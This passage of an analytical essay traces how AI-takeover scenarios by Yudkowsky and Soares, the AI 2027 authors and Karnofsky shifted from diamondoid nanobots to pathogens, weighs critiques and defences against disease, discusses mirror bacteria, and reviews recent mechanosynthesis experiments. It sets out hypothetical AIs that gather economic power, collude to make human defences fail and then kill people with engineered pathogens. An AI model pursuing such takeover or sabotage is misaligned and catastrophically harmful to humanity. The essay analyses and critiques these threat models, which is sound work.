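Yudkowsky and Soares explain the change in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the supplement to their book. They "deliberately" told a story in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom, either with ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis. They say humanity would lose even if such technology were impossible, so the book's argument did not need it.

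They did not concede that the chemists were right. They still think the most likely result of building a superintelligence is that it finds some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses". The supplement keeps most of the 2022 scenario, with tiny replicators that spread through the air until almost everyone has inhaled one and then release a poison on a timer.

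The supplement also revises Freitas's estimate of how fast airborne replicators could multiply, which suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares had not given up on the idea. Freitas had given his machines heavy shielding because he assumed, following *Nanosystems*, that a single radiation strike would disable one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that assumption false and suggest that the fastest possible replicators might consume the biosphere in three hours or in thirty days, but almost certainly not in three years.

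Their notes on the plot contain better evidence that readers' doubts mattered. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that the story could have jumped from the beginning of its first chapter straight to the last one, where the molecular machines are. They thought such a leap was entirely possible in real life but would make the story feel less plausible, so they tried to write "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". The pandemic belongs to the slower middle part, so they probably included it partly to make the story more believable. But they only describe readers doubting the speed of events, and don't mention the chemistry of diamond.

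Yudkowsky's switch from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria is the only case where an author clearly responded to the chemical objection. He changed the label but did not move to pathogens, since the weapon was still a hard, artificial replicator. In a discussion of titotal's second essay, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky also defended his comparison of proteins to things held together by static cling. He thought it was the right fact to start with for an audience that had no idea why anything might outperform a bacterium. His longer explanation, about which designs evolution can reach, was more abstract and harder to follow.

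The machines at the end of Sable's story are also closer to biology than the ones in "AGI Ruin". In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list "neo-ribosomes", artificial versions of the cell's protein factories, along with other "tiny molecular machines". They point out that human researchers are already trying to make synthetic ribosomes, and describe the ending as their best guess about what is physically possible. Starting from something laboratories already work on makes the technology easier to defend, though they do not give that as their reason.

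Kokotajlo had argued with titotal about nanotechnology at length before he helped write AI 2027. He already thought that superintelligences would probably find something easier to build with than diamondoid. Later in the discussion, he said he had never assumed that nanotechnology must come before an AI takeover. titotal replied that a technology invented after a takeover has no bearing on whether AIs could use it to defeat humanity.

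In AI 2027, the AIs win with robots and pathogens while nanobots are still an emerging technology, an order of events that fits what Kokotajlo believed in 2023. He could have written this without changing his mind, although arguing with titotal may have made him think harder about the order. The introduction to AI 2027 describes how the authors tested the story but does not explain their choice of weapon.

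There is a circumstantial link in Karnofsky's case too. He helped lead Open Philanthropy, whose 2015 review had found little consensus about whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible, so he had good reason to know that a scenario based on it would be controversial. But he explained his approach by saying the danger didn't depend on superintelligence, and he was willing to refer readers to the nanotechnology version.

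None of these writers says that scientists' objections made them replace nanobots with pathogens. But the objections came before the scenarios of 2025, one objection changed Yudkowsky's vocabulary, and he and Soares cared about what readers would find plausible. It is reasonable to suspect, though not established, that years of arguments about diamond had made nanobots less attractive as a main example.

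### A weapon the argument does not depend on

These writers could easily replace nanobots with pathogens in their scenarios because they did not think their conclusion depended on a particular weapon. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the Sable story "isn't a prediction". Each choice in a plot may be plausible, but the combined probability quickly becomes very small as choices are added. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it.

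Readers of AI 2027 had the same argument. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted much of the scenario for the sake of discussion but doubted that the AIs could kill everyone so easily. The LessWrong post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* answered that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can think of.

If that is right, the objections to diamondoid nanobots could lead an author to choose a different example without becoming any less worried. It also makes the broader thesis hard to test, because its defenders can answer the refutation of one weapon by saying the AI would use another. A detailed scenario is useful partly because critics can check its details, but that benefit is lost if errors in them never count against the thesis. Buterin's reply did examine the details, and it identified difficulties with pathogens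 that the objections to diamondoid nanobots had not raised.

### Other reasons to choose biology

COVID-19 can explain at most part of the move from nanobots to pathogens. It had given every reader first-hand experience of a pandemic, so authors no longer had to explain how a disease could disrupt the whole world. But Yudkowsky was still writing about diamondoid bacteria in the middle of the pandemic, and his and Soares's notes on Sable's expansion and on the ending do not mention COVID-19.

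Progress in predicting protein structures could support either kind of story. Yudkowsky's nanobot scenario had long begun with an AI learning to predict these structures, so he took AlphaFold 2's success as support. titotal drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that anyone who wanted working molecular machines quickly should build on biology. DNA and proteins had already been through more than three billion years of evolution, and researchers now had much better tools for working with them, while diamond machinery had no similar foundation.

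Language models probably had a larger effect. When Yudkowsky first described his scenario, the AI was an imaginary superintelligence with no particular design. By 2025, writers could start with products people used every day and ask what slightly better ones might do. AI companies were testing whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out. AI 2027 describes a model of this kind in its early bioweapons passage. Nobody ran comparable tests for diamond nanotechnology, which had no established methods to test a model on.

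The choice of weapon also depends on how capable the author assumes the AI to be. A superintelligence can plausibly invent a technology that human engineers have failed to build, but an AI with roughly human abilities needs a weapon that human specialists might develop. Karnofsky assumed roughly human abilities in his 2022 essay, which came before titotal's critique, and that assumption explains his choice of bioweapons better than the chemistry of diamond does. It is a weaker explanation for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because Sable becomes superintelligent, though Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately limited its technology.

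Some of these authors also wanted to reach policymakers. The AI 2027 team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts each in AI governance and AI technology. The team compared its project to US military war games about Taiwan. Officials who attend such exercises already know about pandemics and have agencies that prepare for them, while a diamond replicator would need a long introduction. A pathogen is therefore more convenient, but the team does not say that convenience influenced its choice.

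titotal had warned about a related problem in 2023. People with a background in chemistry who heard the phrase "covalently bonded equivalents of biology" would stop listening, while people who accepted anything that sounded scientific would stay. titotal called such phrases "gullibility filters". An author who wanted scientists to take AI risk seriously therefore had a reason to drop the language of diamondoid machines, whether or not the machines were possible.

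### What a pathogen avoids

The strongest objections to diamondoid bacteria do not apply to ordinary bacteria. Living cells need no vacuum, cope with constant shaking from heat, and obtain energy and raw materials outside a factory. A virus needs even less machinery of its own, because it uses that of the cells it infects.

A diamond replicator would have to outperform living things, but a pathogen only has to spread between people and harm them, as natural diseases have done throughout history. Two of the five claims that the diamond scenario requires, that the replicator is physically possible and that it can replicate outdoors, are therefore settled for pathogens in general. Pathogens also don't require a path from proteins to diamond.

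The claim about testing also applies to pathogens, because an AI would have to turn a design into something real, and a biological design can fail for reasons no one predicted. Biology has many working laboratories, trained people and large collections of data, so the AI would not have to create a new field of engineering first. But titotal's point about the pace of experiments still applies, and there is still a risk that somebody notices. In Sable's story, Yudkowsky and Soares give the AI time, money, human helpers and a specialised biomedical AI before the pandemic begins, whereas the AI in "AGI Ruin" needed little more than email and one unwitting helper.

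### Survivors and defences

Killing many people is much easier than killing everyone. In *When to Worry*, Adalja agrees with most experts that an infectious disease could be catastrophic but could not cause human extinction. One of his examples is a species of rat that died out from a parasite. The rats lived on a single island and had nowhere to go, whereas people live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive, and even a 99.99% death rate would leave 800,000.

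An AI that released several diseases and then attacked the survivors would be unlike any outbreak in history, so the historical record offers only limited reassurance. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that extinction in general would require events that have been very rare or have never happened, which leaves its likelihood deeply uncertain. *AI 2027* adds drones to its scenario, evidently because disease alone was not expected to kill everyone.

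Buterin objected that people could defend themselves. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he estimated that better air might cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system in people's airways by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so with these defences they would infect at most one, and outbreaks would die out.

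The result depends heavily on the estimates. Buterin estimated a total reduction by a factor of 10 to 20. At 10, each person with measles would still infect between 1.2 and 1.8 others, enough for the disease to keep spreading. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each defence works as well alongside the others as it does alone. But Buterin added that routine genetic sequencing of viruses would make it hard for a disease to spread worldwide unnoticed, as it must in AI 2027. AI 2027 also lists nanobots and Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around the Sun, among its emerging technologies. Buterin argued that a world advancing that fast should be able to afford air filters and sensors.

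*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replied that AIs would be designing the defences. In the scenario, all the most capable AIs have joined the same coalition, so they could make sure that any defence that threatened their plan failed. This answer is good if people depend completely on those AIs, but weaker if people install simple defences beforehand or keep some that they can check without AI. The disagreement is then about how much control people have lost before the attack, and very little about biology.

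### What a pathogen cannot build

In the older scenario, the nanobots that kill people can also replace their industry, which pathogens can't do. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the replicators can join together to make large structures such as power plants. The AI can therefore attack at once, because it doesn't need people to keep its computers running.

Unlike the proposed nanobots, a pathogen would not replace the human labor an AI depends on. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people currently mine the materials, run the grid and make the chips. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. It would first need robots that could maintain and expand an industrial economy, or enough living people willing to do the work.

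The later scenarios are longer and more political partly because their authors had to solve this problem. Karnofsky's AIs acquire property, servers and factories before they fight. In the summary of AI 2027, people deploy millions of superintelligent AIs because they are so useful, and the AIs attack only after the robot economy is in place. Sable's pandemic leaves survivors who keep society going while AI takes over more of the work.

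Moving to pathogens therefore makes the weapon more believable but the plan more demanding. The AI has to persuade people to give it power over the economy, or take that power, before it can safely kill them, so most of the takeover is complete by the time it uses the pathogen. The 2022 scenario required very little human help, though it relied on a far less likely machine.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which would fall between ordinary pathogens and artificial replicators. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

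Immune systems and natural predators recognise other organisms partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. The scientists feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and urged researchers not to try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

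The case that mirror life is physically possible is much stronger than the case for a diamond replicator. For practical purposes, chemistry works the same way in mirror image, so a mirror cell in a mirror-image environment should work as well as an ordinary cell does in ours. It is less certain how well a mirror cell would feed and spread in the existing environment. No mirror cell exists to copy or modify, so somebody would have to make the first one. In that respect, mirror life is more like Drexler's machines than like an altered version of an existing germ.

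AI 2027 appeared four months after the warning and used the idea in its more hopeful ending. Researchers ask a model called Safer-3 to name the most dangerous thing it could do, and it offers plans for a mirror organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. AI 2027 could draw on a warning from scientists in the relevant fields, whereas the people who worked most closely with diamond surfaces had mainly explained why the nanobot scenario was far off.

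A reader asked the LessWrong blogger who had dismissed grey goo in 2023 whether mirror life was a reason to reconsider. The reader argued that mirror life showed evolution had left some possible designs untried, so there might be others even if diamond didn't work. The blogger answered that mirror life was a different subject, because a mirror organism would be no more capable or efficient than an ordinary one and might only be harder for immune systems to deal with. The blogger was not very worried about it and suspected that the sudden attention was a fad or politically motivated. But the blogger regarded artificial pathogens in general as a major concern, and saw no real benefit in making mirror life.

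The blogger was right that mirror life does not make the diamond scenario more plausible. A mirror cell is still a soft machine full of water, so its existence would not show whether dry machines could copy themselves. The guess about the scientists' motives is irrelevant to whether an immune system would recognise the organism. A modest form of the reader's argument also holds, because mirror life is a design that evolution appears never to have produced on Earth. Yudkowsky had argued that an artificial replicator would be deadly because its materials were so much stronger than flesh, but a mirror bacterium could be as fragile as an ordinary one and still be dangerous if nothing recognised it.

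## Carbon placed by mechanical force, 2025–2026

In August 2025, a month before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa released its first experimental paper on molecular tools. By June 2026, its researchers had pulled chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon, put pairs of carbon atoms in their place, and joined some of the pairs into short chains. They drove these reactions by moving molecules together and apart, with no applied voltage.

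The work had gone on in private for years. In *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a Somewhereville blog post about the August paper, Damian Allis wrote that he and his colleagues had stopped publishing on diamondoid mechanosynthesis after 2011 and had filed patent applications instead. A reader who had seen the patents replied that they had wondered whether anyone had tried the ideas. titotal had reasonably but wrongly taken the shortage of papers as a sign that the field was fairly dead.

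The company also had far more money than Moriarty's team. Wang's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* puts the Canadian government's contribution at $40 million, roughly ten times Moriarty's grant, and says the first intended products were unforgeable documents. Wang, the blogger who had blamed a lack of funding when he argued with Jones, was one of the company's first investors. The results partly support his complaint about funding, though the company also chose an easier surface than diamond.

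### The inverted microscope

The sharp tip of an ordinary scanning probe microscope can change whenever it touches something, which was one reason Moriarty's team failed on diamond. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this problem by making the tip broad and flat and standing sharp molecules upright on the sample.

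When the flat tip passes over a tall molecule, the current flows through that molecule, so the image shows the atoms on the face of the tip. The tip is the workpiece, and the molecule is both the imaging point and the tool that reacts with it. Switching to another molecule is like fitting a new tip, but it takes only a small sideways movement, and the operator can immediately image the same patch of silicon.

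To make the tip, the team etches a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and heats it to 1,200°C for five minutes in a vacuum. The top becomes a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. The team can repeat the heating at least a dozen times, getting a fresh surface of similar size each time. They had earlier tried to shape silicon tips inside the microscope, which took from a few hours to a month and often failed.

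The tools had to stand upright reliably. The tool in the August 2025 paper is a single germanium atom with four short arms, three of which bond to the silicon while the fourth points upwards. Its designers wanted a rigid body on loose legs, a good fit with the spacing of the silicon atoms, and a reactive end the microscope could reach. They showed that the molecules stood as intended but did not build anything with them.

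Barrera and colleagues used a larger molecule of about 50 atoms. Its body is an adamantane cage with germanium at one corner. Three legs attach it to the silicon sample, and a carbon dimer, capped with an iodine atom, points up from the germanium. Chemists make these molecules by ordinary synthesis, and the team deposits them on the silicon as a vapour. Because the sample holds the tool, it doesn't need the inverted diamond pyramid that Freitas once proposed as a handle.

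The team first used the tool to remove hydrogen from a hydrogen-capped silicon tip. It removed a single atom in 27 of 28 trials, but only 20 of those were the intended atom. In the remaining trial, the tool seems to have broken, and the tip came too close and lost a large patch of hydrogen. In a second set of trials, the team tried to remove another hydrogen atom to make a pair of bare sites. They removed one atom in all 24 trials and made the intended pair in 21. If the two steps are independent, the chance of making the intended pair this way is about 63%.

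### Placing a carbon dimer

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports the next step, adding carbon with the same tool at 4 degrees above absolute zero (4 K). Each placement took five steps.

1. The operator uses voltage pulses to knock two hydrogen atoms off the tip, one on each side of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two reactive silicon atoms on a surface that is otherwise almost entirely capped.
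2. Away from that site, the operator raises the voltage until the tool loses its iodine cap. The carbon dimer now has an unpaired electron and will bond to almost anything it meets.
3. The operator lines up the tool with the middle of the pair of sites, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the control that normally adjusts the height of the tip.
4. The tip moves towards the tool, draws back, and takes an image. If nothing has changed, the operator repeats the approach 50 picometres deeper, a distance less than half the length of the dimer.
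5. When the image changes, the operator moves to a fresh molecule and uses it to inspect the site.

In the team's simulations, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the two silicon atoms as the surfaces come together. As the surfaces move apart, the bond between germanium and carbon breaks. The dimer briefly stands upright, then tips across the trough and bonds to the second silicon atom.

In the laboratory, the tool released its carbon in the great majority of attempts, which the calculated bond energies did not predict. In small stand-in molecules, the germanium–carbon bond, which has to break, was calculated to be slightly stronger (5.200 eV) than the silicon–carbon bond, which has to hold (5.139 eV).

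The team could also put a second dimer on top of one already in place. The two joined into a four-carbon chain attached to the silicon at both ends. Cowie and colleagues built two such chains side by side and measured how often each step worked.

| Step | Carbon atoms in the pattern | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first dimer | 2 | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
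| Place a second dimer beside it | 4 | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one dimer into a chain of four | 6 | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other dimer | 8 | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

In nine of the 24 failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead of leaving its carbon there. It probably pulled out a silicon atom once. Most of the other failures left odd features that the team never saw again, but one wrong structure kept appearing in the last step. It may have formed when the tool bonded to the finished chain next to its target, or when the new chain bonded to that finished chain after the tool let go.

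That structure appeared at the most crowded of the four sites. In the 2004 simulations of diamond, the number of wrong positions a dimer could take also grew as neighbouring sites filled. Placing a second dimer beside the first was the most reliable step, so crowding does not always cause trouble. But nearly every site inside a solid object has close neighbours, so the 84% may be a better guide than the 97% to how well the method would work there.

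The largest pattern was an X made of nine dimers, or 18 carbon atoms. The dimers stayed in place for days or weeks.

### How the team identified the carbon

The team had to infer what they had made, because a microscope image doesn't directly show which atoms are present. The new features matched simulated images, sat in the middle of a trough, where no known surface defect sits, and appeared only after the tool's own image had changed in the expected way. The match was less exact for the four-atom chain, whose simulated image has a dark line that is missing from the real one. Cowie and colleagues attribute the difference to limited resolution.

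The company also made carbon dimers on silicon by a different method. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, let small hydrocarbon molecules land on bare silicon and used electrons from the microscope to strip off their hydrogen. This left carbon dimers in three arrangements, including the one across a trough. The electrons and the molecular tool leave different kinds of debris, so the two methods are unlikely to lead to the same misidentification.

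All of these results come from one company, which holds patents on the technique. Blue and colleagues state that the data behind the June 2026 paper are part of the company's intellectual property and are not public, though academics may request them. Repeating the work in another laboratory would be useful, and nothing about the equipment seems to rule that out.

### Bare silicon and a redesigned tool

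In the June paper, Blue and colleagues tried the same tool on silicon with no hydrogen on it. The tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%, compared with 93% on the prepared surface. The gap in reliability is wider still, because the 107 dimers landed in several different arrangements, while all 184 on the prepared surface landed in the intended one.

Hydrogen made the difference because a capped surface with two openings gives the dimer only one good place to settle. Bare silicon offers several, and its atoms come loose more easily, so the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon. Blue and colleagues could plan no more than about five steps in a row. At 54% a step, five consecutive successes would happen about 5% of the time, even if the arrangement did not matter.

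The researchers then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs so that it could attach to the sample in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, though 163 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The results show that the designers could change what a tool did by changing a few of its atoms.

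They used this tool to cut an L shape by removing about ten silicon atoms, one after another. Sometimes a single pull freed two atoms and left one of them on the surface. The team saw the stray atom in the next image and picked it up with another tool. This was a simple form of error correction in which a person decided what to do.

### From eight atoms to a cubic micrometre

Multiplying the rates in the table (0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844) gives an estimated 70% chance that the whole eight-carbon pattern would come out right. Because the last step was attempted only 32 times, the true figure could be anywhere from just under 60% to about 84%. The estimate assumes that the steps are independent and leaves out any failures in preparing the sites.

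A replicator the size of a bacterium would have a volume of about one cubic micrometre. That much diamond contains about 1.8 × 10^11 atoms, or 9 × 10^10 dimers. Open Philanthropy lists mechanosynthesis at more than a million operations a second among the capabilities Drexler proposed. One arm placing a million dimers a second would take about 25 hours to build that volume of diamond. The actual time would be longer, because the arm also has to remove hydrogen, cap surfaces and reload its tools.

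Cowie and colleagues do not give a time per placement in their main text. The operator takes a new image after every approach, so an hour is a plausible guess for each placement. At that rate, one microscope would need about 10 million years to build the cube. Even at one placement a minute, it would need about 170,000 years. Matching the speed of Drexler's single arm would take 3.6 billion microscopes, each placing one dimer an hour.

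Faster machines would still make too many mistakes. Over all four steps, 327 of 351 attempts succeeded (93.2%). At that rate, the chance of a perfect structure falls below half after ten placements, and a structure of 100 dimers would come out perfect about once in 1,200 tries. The cube would contain about six billion errors, if an error did not stop the work. MIT Technology Review once gave one error in a billion as the limit for building an assembler, and at that error rate the cube would contain about 90 errors.

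Inspection could narrow this gap, because the microscope shows the result of every step. Drexler's 1981 rule gives the final error rate as the raw rate multiplied by the share of errors that inspection misses. With a raw rate of 6.8%, a builder who wanted one error in a billion could miss only one mistake in about 70 million and would have to repair all the others. So far the team has shown how to pick up a loose silicon atom, but not how to remove a carbon dimer that has bonded in the wrong place.

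These figures describe a laboratory experiment in its first year of publication, and its designers were not trying to make it fast. Automation could probably speed it up a great deal. But even at a thousand times the speed, one microscope would still have to work for 10,000 years, so any useful factory would need an enormous number of tools working at once.

### What happened to the old objections

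Of the critiques, Smalley's claims that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky hold up least well against these results. One tool guided the reaction without a separate manipulator for each atom, and it released its carbon at suitable sites. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics newsletter, concludes that both problems proved to be matters of design in these limited systems. That conclusion is fair, but stickiness is still a problem, since the same tool released its carbon 93% of the time on one surface and 54% of the time on another.

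Smalley's better objection, that only a very short list of reactions would work reliably, is weaker than it was but still stands. The team has now shown four useful reactions: removing hydrogen, putting carbon on silicon, joining carbon to carbon, and removing silicon. Freitas and Merkle's 2008 plan for making diamond needed nine tools and 65 reaction sequences. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts indicate that the company will next try carbon fragments with hydrogen attached. These are harder to place because their orientation matters.

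The experiments support both Jones's warning that surfaces can rearrange and Freitas and Merkle's argument that capping would keep them stable. When Blue and colleagues removed neighbouring atoms from bare silicon, the atoms around the gaps moved and formed new pairs, even at 4 K. This fits Jones's concern, which was with the bare patches that appear during construction. On hydrogen-capped silicon, Cowie and colleagues saw no such movement around their dimers, as Freitas and Merkle's argument implied.

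Nobody has yet tested the method on diamond. In the Hacker News discussion of *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*, the poster, gene-h (2026), argued that adding carbon to silicon is similar to building diamond because the two have the same crystal structure. They do, but atoms in diamond are about a third closer together, so the tool would have to aim more precisely. The carbon chains also differ from diamond in that each atom in a chain is bonded to two neighbours, while each atom inside a diamond is bonded to four.

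A germanium tool might leave its dimer more readily on diamond than on silicon, because Blue and colleagues calculate that a dimer bonds more strongly to carbon than to germanium. But the calculated energies for silicon were a poor guide to what happened, and someone would first have to make a clean, flat diamond surface, the step where Moriarty's team got stuck. In a 2026 conference abstract, Blue, Ahmed and colleagues describe other surfaces as feasible without naming any.

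The results also don't confirm the simulations of Freitas and Merkle's original germanium tool. That tool was designed to hold its dimer by two bonds, while the new one holds it upright by a single bond. The new tool follows the same approach and may well be a better design, but nobody has reported making the original and bringing it near a surface.

Temperature remains an obstacle. The carbon placements all took place at 4 K, where a tool shakes only about a ninth as far as it would at room temperature, and in a vacuum more than a trillion times thinner than air. Silicon removal has worked at 77 K, where a tool shakes about half as far as at room temperature, which is encouraging. A factory could provide the cold and the vacuum, but a replicator in the open air or in someone's bloodstream could not.

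The method has not produced a three-dimensional part either. The four-atom chains rise above the surface, and Cowie and colleagues see them as a first step towards building upwards. But a gear or a bearing needs many layers of atoms bonded in all directions, and nobody has yet completed a second layer. The experiments therefore don't show how such parts would slide, turn or wear.

Each tool molecule works only once, and the operator moves on to the next after it has given up its carbon. This avoids the reloading cycle that Moriarty considered practically impossible in 2004. Single use may not matter much in a laboratory, since nine square centimetres of silicon would hold 90 billion usable molecules if each took up a square 100 nanometres wide. But each molecule has about 50 atoms and delivers only two. A replicator would need tools it could reload, because with disposable ones it would have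 to make or find about 25 atoms' worth of tool for every atom it placed.

A replicator would also have to make its own tools. In these experiments, chemists made the tools, engineers made the tip and the microscope, and people or their software chose every move. No product of mechanosynthesis was used to make another. The company has shown that a designed tool can place carbon where its operator wants it, which a self-copying machine would need to do, but it has not begun to show replication.

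### How people reacted

People connected with the company made the strongest claims. Allis's biographical note on Somewhereville describes the experiments as "resolving a feasibility debate" that had lasted more than three decades. The experiments did settle whether a tool could place carbon by mechanical force, but Jones and Moriarty had never denied that, and most of their doubts concerned later steps. Wang quotes Jeremy Barton, who ran the experimental programme, as saying that the work "fully validates the theories developed over the past forty years", but those theories include gears, motors and factories, which nobody has tried to build.

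Wang more modestly estimates that the company has demonstrated, or strongly implied, 60 to 70% of the early requirements in a roadmap for a molecular workstation. He lists diamond surfaces and the use of several tools at once among the weaker areas. He also says he knows things about the company that he cannot disclose, so readers can't fully check his estimate.

On Hacker News, someone posting under Barton's name wrote that the basic question of feasibility was settled and the next was scale: "We need LOTS of manipulators." Other readers agreed that scale was the problem but were less hopeful. One thought practical uses were more than a decade away, and that making any material in quantity would take billions of these processes running at once. Another compared the experiment to the crystal-and-wire detectors of early radio, and said it might be the beginning of mechanosynthesis or might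 remain a parlour trick.

Future Timeline, a popular technology website, called the work a substantial advance because earlier methods had depended on molecules landing and reacting at random. Biostasis took a similar view but warned against treating assemblers as inevitable. It asked whether the company could reload its tools, work in parallel and build in three dimensions, and whether anyone else could reproduce the results.

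Independent specialists seem to have published little about the experiments, and neither Moriarty nor titotal appears to have assessed them. Their earlier statements still look fairly accurate. Moriarty called it hopelessly optimistic to expect even a basic version of the cycle within five years, and it took more than twenty. He also said in 2005 that one successful cycle would not open the floodgates. titotal's doubts about placing a single dimer now look too strong, but titotal's estimate of at least 60 years was for the whole technology.

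Writers on AI risk have paid little attention to the results. The LessWrong post *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* reproduces the abstract of the May paper, and the comments under it are about a missing link. There is little sign that writers on AI takeover have returned to nanobots as their main example. The experiments give them little reason to, since a machine that works at 4 K in a vacuum would make a poor weapon, and most of these writers had already decided that their argument did not depend on nanotechnology.

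The comment under Barton's name included one proposal that resembles Yudkowsky's scenario: use protein engineering and folded DNA to make cruder manipulators, buildable today, and use those to work up to machines that place every atom. This is essentially the route Drexler described in 1981. The comment contains no design for it, and the company's reactions used neither proteins nor DNA.
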